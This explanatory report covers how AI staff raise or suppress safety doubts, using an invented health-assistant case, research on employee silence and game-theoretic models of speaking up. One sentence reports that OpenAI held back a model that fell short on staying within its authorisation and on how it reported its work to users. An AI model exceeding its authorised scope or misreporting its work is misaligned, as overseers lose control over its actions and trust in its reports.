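# Dissent, whistleblowing and personal responsibility in AI development teams

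## Who decides what in an AI development team

Dissent in AI development occurs when someone who builds or tests an AI system expresses disagreement with a decision of their own organisation by objecting, refusing to take part or resigning. Whistleblowing occurs when an insider goes outside the ordinary line of command to disclose wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Both start from a doubt, meaning a team member's belief, voiced or not, that a system or a decision may be unsafe or wrong. "Responsible" has several senses, but if the system later harms people, the question of personal responsibility is who was to blame and whether an earlier objection lessens the objector's share.

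How much an objection can achieve depends on who has the power to make which decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies that build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish detailed rules about this. Smaller firms that build products on such models rarely publish similar rules.

### From training to release

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers choose the training data and the method, then run a procedure that adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards answers that people or other models have rated highly. A firm that wants a health assistant will usually skip the initial training, which is the most expensive part. Its engineers take a finished general model, give it instructions and medical reference material, and perhaps train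 it some more on medical conversations.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the life of a model into three stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. During internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. External deployment opens it to people and organisations outside the company. A model moves from one stage to the next only after a safety review.

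Evaluators supply most of the evidence for such a review. They write test tasks or conversations, run the model on them and score the results. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they begin with automated tests. Where the results are unclear, they can add slower work such as consulting outside experts or red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Some evaluators come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four organisations that would work on its premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release.

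A safety team decides which dangers to test for and what to do about those it finds. The duties OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness included modelling threats, setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needs extra safeguards or restrictions (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Other safety staff take over after release. OpenAI's platform safety teams write the usage policies, watch how the model behaves with real users, act against violations and pass what they learn to colleagues who work on earlier stages (OpenAI, 2025). The boundaries between such teams change. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026).

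The lead developer is whoever has technical authority over a system's design and the recommendation to release it. The job title may be research lead, technical lead or head of engineering. Researchers, evaluators and safety staff report their findings to the lead developer, who chooses which faults the team fixes, which it covers with a safeguard and which it leaves. Executives then approve or reject the recommendation. They seldom have time to repeat the technical work behind it, so the way the lead developer presents a test result can determine their decision.

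### Who can stop a release

Large developers have written down part of this procedure in safety frameworks, which are published rules for testing models and deciding when a model is too risky to release. A system card is a report that the developer publishes when it launches a model, describing the safety tests, their results and the safeguards. Outsiders see an edited version of the evidence. OpenAI, for instance, reserves the right to redact or summarise what it discloses in order to protect intellectual property or safety.

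At OpenAI, evaluators' results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from several departments. The group judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards suffice, then recommends release, further tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. The same leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them and can demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. These rules come from the April 2025 version. OpenAI was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

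Anthropic's procedure centres on a Risk Report, which covers all its publicly deployed models and appears every three to six months. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft the report and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to approve any model development or deployment that depends on it. They send their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust need to approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

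In both companies, the people who know the test results best give advice, and one or two executives decide. An evaluator or safety specialist who disagrees has no veto. Dissenters at Anthropic are in a somewhat stronger position, because its rules require that directors and trustees receive internal criticism along with the decision.

Elsewhere the rules are often vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's at 34%. For most of the companies, the researchers could not tell who made the final decision or had a veto. The scores cover written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. In California, a large developer that breaks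 its own framework now risks a fine of up to one million dollars per violation, as Kodama and Chen explain.

Companies sometimes hold a model back. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

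Safety frameworks, however, concern disasters. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses from a single incident. A chatbot that tells one patient to take too much of a medicine falls far below both thresholds. Companies have other policies for such risks, and decisions about them are more likely to go through the ordinary product hierarchy, where the lead developer's recommendation matters most.

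### What makes disagreement in AI projects unusual

Engineers disagree about safety in every industry, but four features of AI projects change what engineers can know, what they can show to others and what they could lose.

A language model learns its behaviour through training rather than following rules that developers write line by line. If conventional software gives a wrong drug dose, a programmer can look for the faulty instruction and correct it. When a language model makes the same error, no single line is at fault, and developers have to try more training, a filter or a new instruction, any of which may work only partly. When OpenAI revised the Model Spec, its long published description of how its models should behave, in October 2026, it said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model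 guidelines*. Correcting one habit can also disturb another. CBS News reported that Jain described a trade-off in GPT-6.1 Astra between staying within its authorised scope and persisting with a task when it met obstacles. As a result, someone who objects to a model's behaviour can seldom identify the defect itself, and a lead developer can seldom promise that a fix will keep working.

Tests only sample what a model will do, because users can ask it an unlimited number of questions and the same question may get a different answer on another day. OpenAI treats any one-time test of a model's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because people keep finding better ways to draw those capabilities out. It decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Two competent people can therefore disagree about release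 based on the same results without either having made a mistake.

Secrecy limits who can check whether a concern is justified. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, so companies guard them against both thieves and their own staff. Anthropic's security plans, first published in October 2024, include several clearance levels, role-based permissions and separate compartments for sensitive material such as training techniques (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI monitors its systems for unusual activity by insiders. A worried engineer may therefore see only part of the evidence and be unable to show even that part to an expert friend. Collecting documents to support a concern could also look like the start of a leak. However, Anthropic commits to sharing unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. OpenAI lets employees request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation,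 and its framework refers them to a company policy for raising concerns.

Leading developers pay many employees partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which gives them a financial stake in the company's success. SiliconANGLE reported that the head of preparedness post at OpenAI carried a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, so even the person whose job is to call for restrictions gains when the company's value rises. Employees usually gain ownership of their equity in instalments over several years, and those who resign early typically give up the instalments still to come. Colleagues also know that an objection that delays a launch may cost them money. Equity gives staff some reason to speak up, since a scandal after release would lower the value of their shares, but the cost of delay is immediate and the scandal may never come.

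### The health assistant, an invented case

The following invented case illustrates these roles, and the rest of the report refers back to it. A company plans to launch a health assistant, a chatbot that answers the public's questions about symptoms and medicines. Nine days before the launch, an evaluator finishes 200 test conversations, finds that the assistant gave dangerous dosage advice in three of them, and objects to the release. The company's executives approve products of this kind on the lead developer's recommendation, and the lead developer ships the assistant on the planned date with an added warning. Some users later follow dangerous dosage advice from the assistant and are harmed.

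Three failures in 200 conversations is an observed rate of 1.5%, or about one in 67. The true long-run rate could differ from this by chance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 4.3%, a test of this size would find three or fewer failures only about one time in forty, and three or more would be about as rare if the rate were 0.3%. Across 100,000 similar conversations, the interval corresponds to roughly 300 to 4,300 instances of dangerous advice.

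The interval accounts only for chance, and it is valid only if real conversations resemble the test ones, which they may not. If the evaluator chose difficult questions, ordinary users will encounter fewer failures than the test suggests. They may encounter more if the test questions were clear and complete, because real users may misspell a drug's name or forget to mention a kidney disease. The three failures may also share a cause. If all three concerned doses for small children, the failure rate would be much higher than average for parents and negligible for everyone else.

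A count of bad answers also cannot show how many people will act on them or how badly those people will be hurt. Some users will ask a pharmacist first, and some dangerous doses do more damage than others. The lead developer added the warning after the 200 conversations, so their results do not show whether users read it or change their behaviour because of it.

More testing would have reduced some of this uncertainty. If the engineers had attempted a repair and the evaluator had then run 200 fresh conversations without a failure, the upper end of the interval would still have been about 1.8%. Bringing it below 0.1% would take about 3,700 conversations without a single dangerous answer. Software can generate that many in a day, but someone competent has to judge the doses. At two minutes an answer, the reading alone would take about 123 hours, which is too much for one pharmacist in nine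 days but manageable for three.

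## How doubt arises in a team and why it often goes unspoken

The evaluator who objects to the health assistant may have colleagues who are also uneasy, but for different reasons. One engineer may distrust the test results, while another may accept them but think the failure rate is too high. Others may worry that the company skipped a step, or that it should not offer medical advice at all. Whether any of them speaks up depends on what they expect to happen to them if they do, and on what they believe their colleagues think.

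### Four kinds of doubt

A doubt about the facts concerns what the system does and how often. The evaluator may suspect that the assistant's true failure rate is closer to 4% than to the 1.5% found in the test. The lead developer may suspect that the test questions were harder than those ordinary users will ask. The team can settle this kind of disagreement with evidence by running more conversations, asking a pharmacist to judge the doses, or studying questions from a small trial.

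People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the evaluator and the lead developer agree that one in 67 of the assistant's answers is dangerous. The lead developer thinks the assistant is an improvement on what people do without it, such as searching the web at night or guessing. The evaluator compares it with a pharmacist and thinks it is far worse. Running more test conversations cannot settle which comparison is right, or whether helping many users justifies injury to a few.

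A doubt about process concerns whether people followed the agreed procedure. For example, the company's rules might require that executives receive the evaluator's full results. If the lead developer passed on only a summary, the evaluator has grounds for complaint even if the assistant turns out to be harmless. A team can also complete every required step and still release something dangerous. Documents and dates can often settle a doubt about process, so it is easier to prove than other kinds of doubt.

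A doubt about purpose concerns whether the project should exist. A team member may think that no company should let software advise sick people on medicines without a professional present, whatever the error rate. At the companies that build the most capable AI models, this doubt can extend to whether anyone should be building them. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of such models. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Irish Times.

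Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, found that software engineers' ethical concerns were harder to resolve when they challenged the organisation's established goals. The researchers asked engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. They advertised the survey on Twitter, on programming forums and at a developer meetup, received 115 responses over 87 days in 2022, and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They sorted the concerns by scope, from a bug, through a deliberate feature and a whole product, to the organisation's reason for existing. The most common concerns were military use (17 respondents), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

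One engineer reported a possible fault in a simulation of construction cranes, and the employer investigated and found a data-entry error. But the same engineer also had to write software that rounded down properties' coordinates when checking whether they qualified for insurance. The engineer warned that rounding would wrongly deny some owners cover, and suggested flagging borderline properties for a further check. The client refused, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire the engineer. Another interviewee, who worked for a payday lender, objected to the business model itself and saw no point in telling the founders, because the only remedy was to close the company.

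People sometimes present one kind of doubt as another that is more likely to persuade. A machine-learning researcher in the same study worried about surveillance but persuaded managers to drop facial identification by arguing that the team was too small to build it. If the company had hired more people, that argument would no longer have applied, even though the concern about surveillance would have remained.

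Doubt may also arise too late or not at all. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, concluded that they often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. Choosing which questions to put in a test set, for example, can look like a purely technical task. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), more than half of 421 developers in a 2024 survey had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

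### Normalisation of deviance

Teams can also lose doubts that they once had. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the name "normalisation of deviance" to a process in which a group repeatedly accepts results outside its own standard until those results seem normal. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of how engineers and managers judged risk in the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Vaughan found a sequence of five steps that recurred from flight to flight:

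1. Engineers notice a signal of possible danger.
2. The organisation officially acknowledges that the risk has risen.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. The organisation officially accepts the risk.
5. The launch goes ahead.

Suppose the health assistant's makers began with a rule that it must never give a dangerous dose. In an early trial among the company's own employees, it gives one in 300 conversations. The engineers record the answer as a fault serious enough to block release, then investigate. They learn that the employee had mistyped the drug's name, noticed that the dose looked odd and asked a pharmacist. They conclude that such failures are rare and that users will catch them, so they change the rule to allow fewer than one dangerous answer in 200. The trial continues for another 500 conversations, and nobody comes to harm.

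The team applies the revised rule to its next decision. When the evaluator later finds three failures in 200, the team compares that result with one in 200 rather than with zero, and the difference looks small enough to handle with a warning label. An engineer who joined after the rule changed may never learn about the earlier one.

In Vaughan's account, normalisation of deviance differs from ordinary misconduct because the people involved follow procedure and write down their reasons, rather than knowingly breaking a rule and perhaps trying to hide it. Insiders see only a series of small, apparently reasonable adjustments, even when an outsider comparing the first standard with the last would see a large departure. Vaughan also found that warning signs were often mixed with reassuring ones, too weak to seem urgent, or so frequent that they became routine.

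The weakest step in the reasoning is inferring safety from a lack of harm. If one conversation in a thousand injured someone, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no injuries in 500 conversations. The engineers took the pharmacist's intervention as evidence that users catch errors, but it was also evidence that the assistant makes errors someone has to catch.

A team can relax a standard without normalising deviance, since the first standard may have been a guess and engineers are supposed to learn from tests. Hindsight can also distort the judgment, because people tend to look for normalised deviance after a disaster and seldom examine teams that relaxed a rule and had no accident. A fairer test is whether the team learned something new about the cause of the failure and decided in advance what result would make it restore the old rule. AI teams need such a test more than most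 because a language model will probably always fail on some questions. A rule of zero failures therefore rarely lasts, and people can move any other limit a little at a time.

### Fear and futility

Organisational silence occurs when many members of an organisation withhold their concerns. It differs from ignorance, since the people involved know of the problem, and from confidentiality, which limits what they may tell outsiders. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* traces it to two common beliefs among employees, that speaking up will bring trouble and that it will make no difference. Even among first-level supervisors, only 29% thought that their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly, according to an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers.

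In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) examined these beliefs by interviewing 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, all of them students in part-time management classes at one university. Thirty-four of them (85%) recalled feeling unable, at least once, to raise an important concern with someone above them. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking to their superiors about problems.

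Interviewees could give more than one reason for their silence. Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", and 27.5% feared damaging a relationship. A quarter thought speaking up would be futile. Only 22.5% mentioned punishment such as losing a job or a promotion, and 20% did not want to embarrass or hurt someone else. Interviewees also cited their lack of experience or rank (32.5%) or a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation (30%).

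Milliken and her co-authors suggest that being labelled a troublemaker harms an employee gradually. Colleagues stop trusting the person, leave them out of discussions and become slower to help. The person's work then suffers, which makes the label look deserved. An evaluator depends on engineers for access to the model and for explanations of how it works, and could lose both without anyone making a decision that looks like punishment.

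Interviewees most commonly reported staying silent about the competence or performance of a colleague or superior (37.5%), followed by problems with the organisation's processes or performance (35%). One in five mentioned ethics or fairness. An objection to releasing the health assistant involves all three, because anyone who calls the product unsafe also implies that the lead developer has misjudged it.

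The sample was small and relatively young, and the interviewees were describing their own past behaviour. Milliken and colleagues thought that any wish to look good would have led these students to under-report their silence. The 85% figure does not give a rate for AI laboratories, but the interviews are good evidence about how employees reason.

Fear and a sense of futility reinforce each other. If an employee thinks an objection has a 50% chance of changing the decision, it may be worth an unpleasant month. If the chance is 2%, even minor unpleasantness is enough to keep the employee quiet. Managers who hear no objections then change nothing, and employees take the lack of change as proof that objecting is useless. That belief can be wrong. Widder and colleagues interviewed an engineer who thought a rushed update to hospital software would endanger patients and refused to work on it. Management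 then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

In the same interviews, engineers named dependants, debts and medical conditions as reasons for keeping quiet, while savings or parents willing to help made it easier to act. One interviewee said that many Indian engineers on American work visas would have to find another job quickly or leave the country if they lost theirs. Another said that a director who was unable to break a contract warned that the sector was small and the interviewee's career in it was nearly over. The respondents chose to take part in a study about ethical concerns, so their accounts cannot be used to estimate how common such experiences are.

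### Silence inside AI companies

Staff at leading AI companies have valuable skills and could often find other work, which ought to make them less afraid to speak up, but they also have more to lose at their current employer. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could forfeit lucrative future payouts. In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, which they dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) implies that these dismissals may have added to the fear.

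*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of respondents said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. This is the largest recent figure for silence. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. Mousicos describes the respondents as "AI workers", which could include a researcher at OpenAI or a programmer adding a chatbot to a shopping site. The question also combines dangerous faults with ordinary worries about accuracy. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how often staff at the leading laboratories hide safety concerns, though the reasons respondents gave resemble those in better-documented studies.

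The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share did not know of or understand their company's internal system for raising concerns. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or make their working lives harder. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Milliken and her colleagues recorded similar fears about being labeled and damaging relationships.

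AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or exactly what share were unaware of the system. Because it campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, people with complaints may be more willing to talk to it. With Coventry University, it has developed an anonymous survey open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta, and it says it will publish a report on the results. Participants need not name their employer, and AIWI asks about industry details to detect impostors. Because participants volunteer, they are still not a random sample of staff.

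Some evidence suggests that employees often do voice their doubts. In its 2025 forum post *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI expected most AI employees to raise concerns internally first, because research and engineering depend on discussion. A journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer that they had usually raised their concerns informally, often more than once, before approaching the press. That experience covers only people who eventually spoke to a journalist, so it leaves out employees who never told anyone.

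### What people predict and what they do

Someone who reads about the health assistant may feel sure they would have objected. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, tested this confidence with 149 students in Amsterdam. An experimenter in formal dress first asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then said that participants in an earlier sensory deprivation experiment had panicked, that some had hallucinated, and that the researchers had ignored two who asked to stop. He said he wanted to repeat the experiment with students, and asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message urging the friends they had named to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects.

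The experimenter left the student to think for three minutes, then for seven more in a second room with a computer, a mailbox and forms from a research ethics committee. A student who thought the research unethical could tick a box on a form and post it anonymously. The sensory deprivation experiment did not exist, and the researchers excluded 11 students who had become suspicious.

They gave a separate group of 138 students a detailed description of the situation and asked them what they would do and what the average student at their university would do.

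| Response | What students did | Predicted for themselves | Predicted for the average student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the message and did not report | 76.5% | 3.6% | 18.8% |
| Refused but did not report | 14.1% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| Reported to the committee | 9.4% | 64.5% | 37.3% |

Of the 14 students who reported the experimenter, nine had first written the message as he asked and five had openly refused. Students who complied tended to explain that the experimenter had expected it or that it was the task. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on six personality measures, but they warned that they could have missed real differences because so few students had refused or reported him.

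The students could leave at any time without penalty and had no salary or equity at stake. Their behaviour suggests that people can go along with an authority even when they have little to lose by defying it. But the students had about ten minutes in an unfamiliar place and no colleague to consult, whereas the health assistant's team has nine days. The experimenter also asked the students to do something wrong, while a silent engineer may only be failing to stop it. Rates of defiance vary greatly with the setting. *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010) reports that only 30% of participants obeyed to the end when ordered to make 15 increasingly hostile comments to another person.

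People also misjudge why others speak up. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a workplace survey of 150 people from many professions. They expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to, and were poor at predicting the importance of loyalty and concern for others. An explanation of silence that considers only pay, rules and managers may therefore leave out an engineer's loyalty to the team or concern for the patients who will use the product.

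### Pluralistic ignorance

People in a launch meeting judge their colleagues' opinions partly by who objects. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately have doubts but each wrongly thinks the others are content. For example, five engineers may all worry about a health assistant's dosage advice. Each tries to look calm while waiting for someone else to react, sees that the other four look calm, and decides that they must have misunderstood something themselves.

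The Amsterdam predictions help to explain the mistake. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a colleague has doubts, and that only people with doubts object. If the engineer believes that 81% of doubters would object, as the students predicted for their peers, the colleague's silence will seem to lower the chance of doubt to about 16%. If only 23.5% of doubters object, as in the experiment, the chance is still about 43%. The laboratory rates may not apply to an office, but anyone who overestimates how readily people speak up will read too much agreement into their silence.

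Pluralistic ignorance also occurs among experienced executives. In a 2005 survey of outside directors of American companies, the management scholars James Westphal and Michael Bednar found that directors tended to underestimate how much their fellow directors shared their concerns about strategy. A safety team with senior members can make the same error.

Formal approval can also conceal doubts. Levin (2026), in *Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns*, studied a global consulting firm whose employees rated aspects of their work in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer. In 20% to 41% of the 44 first interviews, depending on how high a rating counted as favourable, the employee gave a favourable rating but later voiced a serious concern. When employees did describe a concern, they often softened it. A lead developer who asks a team to rate its confidence in a launch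 may therefore receive good scores from people who would express serious reservations in a longer conversation.

Pluralistic ignorance, the mistaken belief that everyone else is content, does not explain every silent group. Of the 34 people in the study by Milliken and colleagues who had kept a concern to themselves, 26 (76%) thought that colleagues knew of the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Staff at Anthropic were in a similar position in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher there and publicly described the dangers of AI. The Irish Times quoted a colleague who wrote in a private group chat, "It's what we've all been saying". Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the reporters that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist or extreme.

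The two situations call for different remedies. An anonymous count of doubts can end pluralistic ignorance by showing people that others share their worry. It helps much less when people already know this and are afraid of what management will do.

### Psychological safety

Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School defined psychological safety in 1999 as a shared belief that a team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. Such risks include admitting a mistake, asking a basic question or contradicting a superior. Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company and found that those with more psychological safety did more to learn from their work, for instance by discussing errors and seeking feedback. The study could not prove that safety caused the learning, since teams may come to feel safer because they learn well.

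Edmondson's earlier research in hospitals, from 1996, is especially relevant to a product that gives doses. She had expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but those teams recorded more. She attributed this to their members feeling able to report errors that nurses elsewhere concealed. A team with no recorded concerns about the health assistant may therefore have a safe product, or its members may be afraid to write anything down.

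A team can have a pleasant atmosphere and secure jobs but still lack psychological safety. Widder and colleagues found that trust and easy access to executives helped engineers raise concerns, but some respondents found it harder to challenge a friendly boss. One interviewee said that remote work had weakened the bond with a manager and made objecting easier. An engineer whose job is secure may still fear ridicule.

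Employees learn how safe it is to speak up in a team by watching what happens to others. One person whom Milliken and her co-authors interviewed had suggested new ideas in a meeting, met looks of disbelief from senior managers and later received unkind emails. Others had become cautious after seeing colleagues treated this way. If the lead developer greets the evaluator's results with sarcasm, an engineer with a separate worry about the assistant learns that mentioning it could bring the same response.

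People who feel safe raising a concern may still lack the power to fix it. Widder and colleagues found that even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, because the outcome depended on managers, clients or the need for revenue. If a company encourages frank discussion but ignores what it hears, employees would be less afraid to speak but could still stay silent because they expect nothing to change.

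### The volunteer's dilemma

A team can stay silent even when everyone wants the problem raised and knows what the others think. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described what is now called the volunteer's dilemma, in which a whole group benefits if one member accepts a personal loss. Suppose that n people know about the assistant's dangerous answers. If at least one speaks, each of them gains v, such as the relief of preventing an injury. Anyone who speaks also suffers a personal loss c, which is smaller than v. If nobody speaks, they all get nothing.

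Each witness would rather speak than let everyone stay silent, but would like it even better if somebody else spoke. Let q be the probability that any one witness stays silent. Speaking yields v − c for certain. Staying silent yields v unless all the other n − 1 witnesses are silent too, so its expected value is v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). If people choose independently and all use the same probability, the situation is stable when both options are worth the same:

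v − c = v(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

It follows that qⁿ⁻¹ = c/v, so each witness stays silent with probability q = (c/v)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n do so is qⁿ = (c/v)^(n/(n−1)). If speaking costs a quarter of what it gains for each witness, c/v is 0.25 and the formula gives these results:

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
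| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

As the number of witnesses grows, each has more reason to leave speaking up to somebody else, and this outweighs the larger number of people who might speak. The chance that nobody speaks therefore rises towards 25%. The cost of speaking has a larger effect. With ten witnesses, the chance that nobody speaks is 8% if the cost is a tenth of the benefit and 46% if it is half.

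Laboratory results support only part of the theory. In a 2017 study, the economists Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith had people play the game in groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the formula predicts, but complete silence also became less common, contrary to the theory. The researchers could explain this by assuming that people choose with some random error, which makes it more likely that at least one member of a large group will speak.

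Real teams also differ from the model's assumptions. A senior engineer with savings risks less by speaking up than a junior one on a work visa, and staff with a large equity stake may not want a delay. Some people value speaking up themselves, even if a colleague has already done so. Witnesses may not know how many others have seen the results, particularly where a company restricts access. They can also talk to each other, object together to share the risk, or wait a day to see whether someone else acts.

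The most doubtful assumption is that one objection is enough. If the lead developer would dismiss one complaint but listen to five, each witness needs to believe that others will join in, and speaking first becomes riskier. When one objection is enough, the group can solve the dilemma by agreeing on who will speak, and the others can stay silent without harm. Companies do something similar when they make reporting dangerous results part of an evaluator's job. In the health assistant's case, the evaluator did speak, and the lead developer released the product anyway.

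## Objecting, refusing and resigning

Someone whose objection fails, as the evaluator's did, can still put it in writing, refuse further work, recruit colleagues or resign. These steps reach different audiences, and some also deprive the company of labour.

### Six forms of dissent

An objection in a meeting is quick, and others can answer it at once. Colleagues who share the doubt learn that they are not alone. But people soon forget what was said, and whoever writes the minutes may soften it. A written objection records the date, the evidence and the request. The evaluator could attach the dangerous answers and ask for a delay until a pharmacist has checked a fix. Executives who missed the meeting can read the message, and nobody who received it can later claim ignorance, which is also why a lead developer may take it as an accusation.

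Someone who refuses a task withholds work as well as agreement. An engineer might decline to write the health assistant's warning because the warning would make an unrepaired fault look repaired. Refusal delays a project only if no colleague will take over the task. Refusal must be open to count as dissent, since an engineer who deliberately works slowly without saying why obstructs a decision without expressing disagreement.

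A collective petition is a request signed by many employees. Managers find it harder to single out one person among hundreds, and the number of signatures shows how widely staff share a view. The wording is usually milder than the most committed signatories would like, because it also has to be acceptable to more cautious ones.

A silent exit is a resignation over a disagreement that the person keeps private. Managers may hear the reason in a final interview, but outsiders can only guess. Chris Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as head of the American government's AI safety agency. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no stated reason. Two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left with friendly farewells on consecutive days in February 2026, according to Tech Brew (2026). Any of the three may have been protesting or may have wanted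 a different job, so their departures are not evidence about safety.

In a public exit, the person resigns and publishes the reasons. They gain an audience but lose access to internal meetings. A public exit is not always whistleblowing, because the person may be giving an opinion about facts that are already public.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explains how leaving and complaining affect each other. When a company, a party or a state gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Objections, refusals and petitions are all voice, and leaving publicly combines voice with exit.

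Managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. But if leaving is too easy, people leave instead of complaining, and those who care most about quality tend to go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian state railway. Once lorries offered an alternative, the customers most likely to protest about bad service moved their goods by road. The railway could rely on public money, so the lost income put little pressure on its managers, and they no longer faced the complaints that might have made them improve the service.

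AI researchers can also switch employers easily. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training new models, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. If many worried employees make the same move, OpenAI's managers will hear fewer objections, but trouble keeping staff may persuade them to change course.

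Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people postpone leaving and object first. It works best when managers know that a loyal employee would still leave at some point. Hirschman saw no such limit among American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. As the policy became more dangerous, each official felt more needed as a restraint on it and so had more reason to stay. Meanwhile, their colleagues came to expect their objections and could discount them.

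### What dissent does to a group's decision

Dissenters can improve a group's thinking even when they are wrong. In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her co-author Kwan showed people strings of letters that included a word in capitals, and asked them to name the first three-letter word they noticed. Most read the capitals forwards. The researchers then told some participants that three people in their group of four had read the capitals backwards, and told others that only one had. All the participants then made as many words as they could from new strings. Those told that three people had read backwards mostly copied that method. Those told that only one had done so read forwards, backwards and in mixed order, and found more words.

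A company might try to get this benefit by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option. Nemeth and her colleagues tested this in studies published in 2001. In one, a member of each group argued for a minority position, either sincerely or as an assigned role. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In another, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held. One possible explanation is that people feel they have dealt with the opposing view once someone has played the role of arguing for it.

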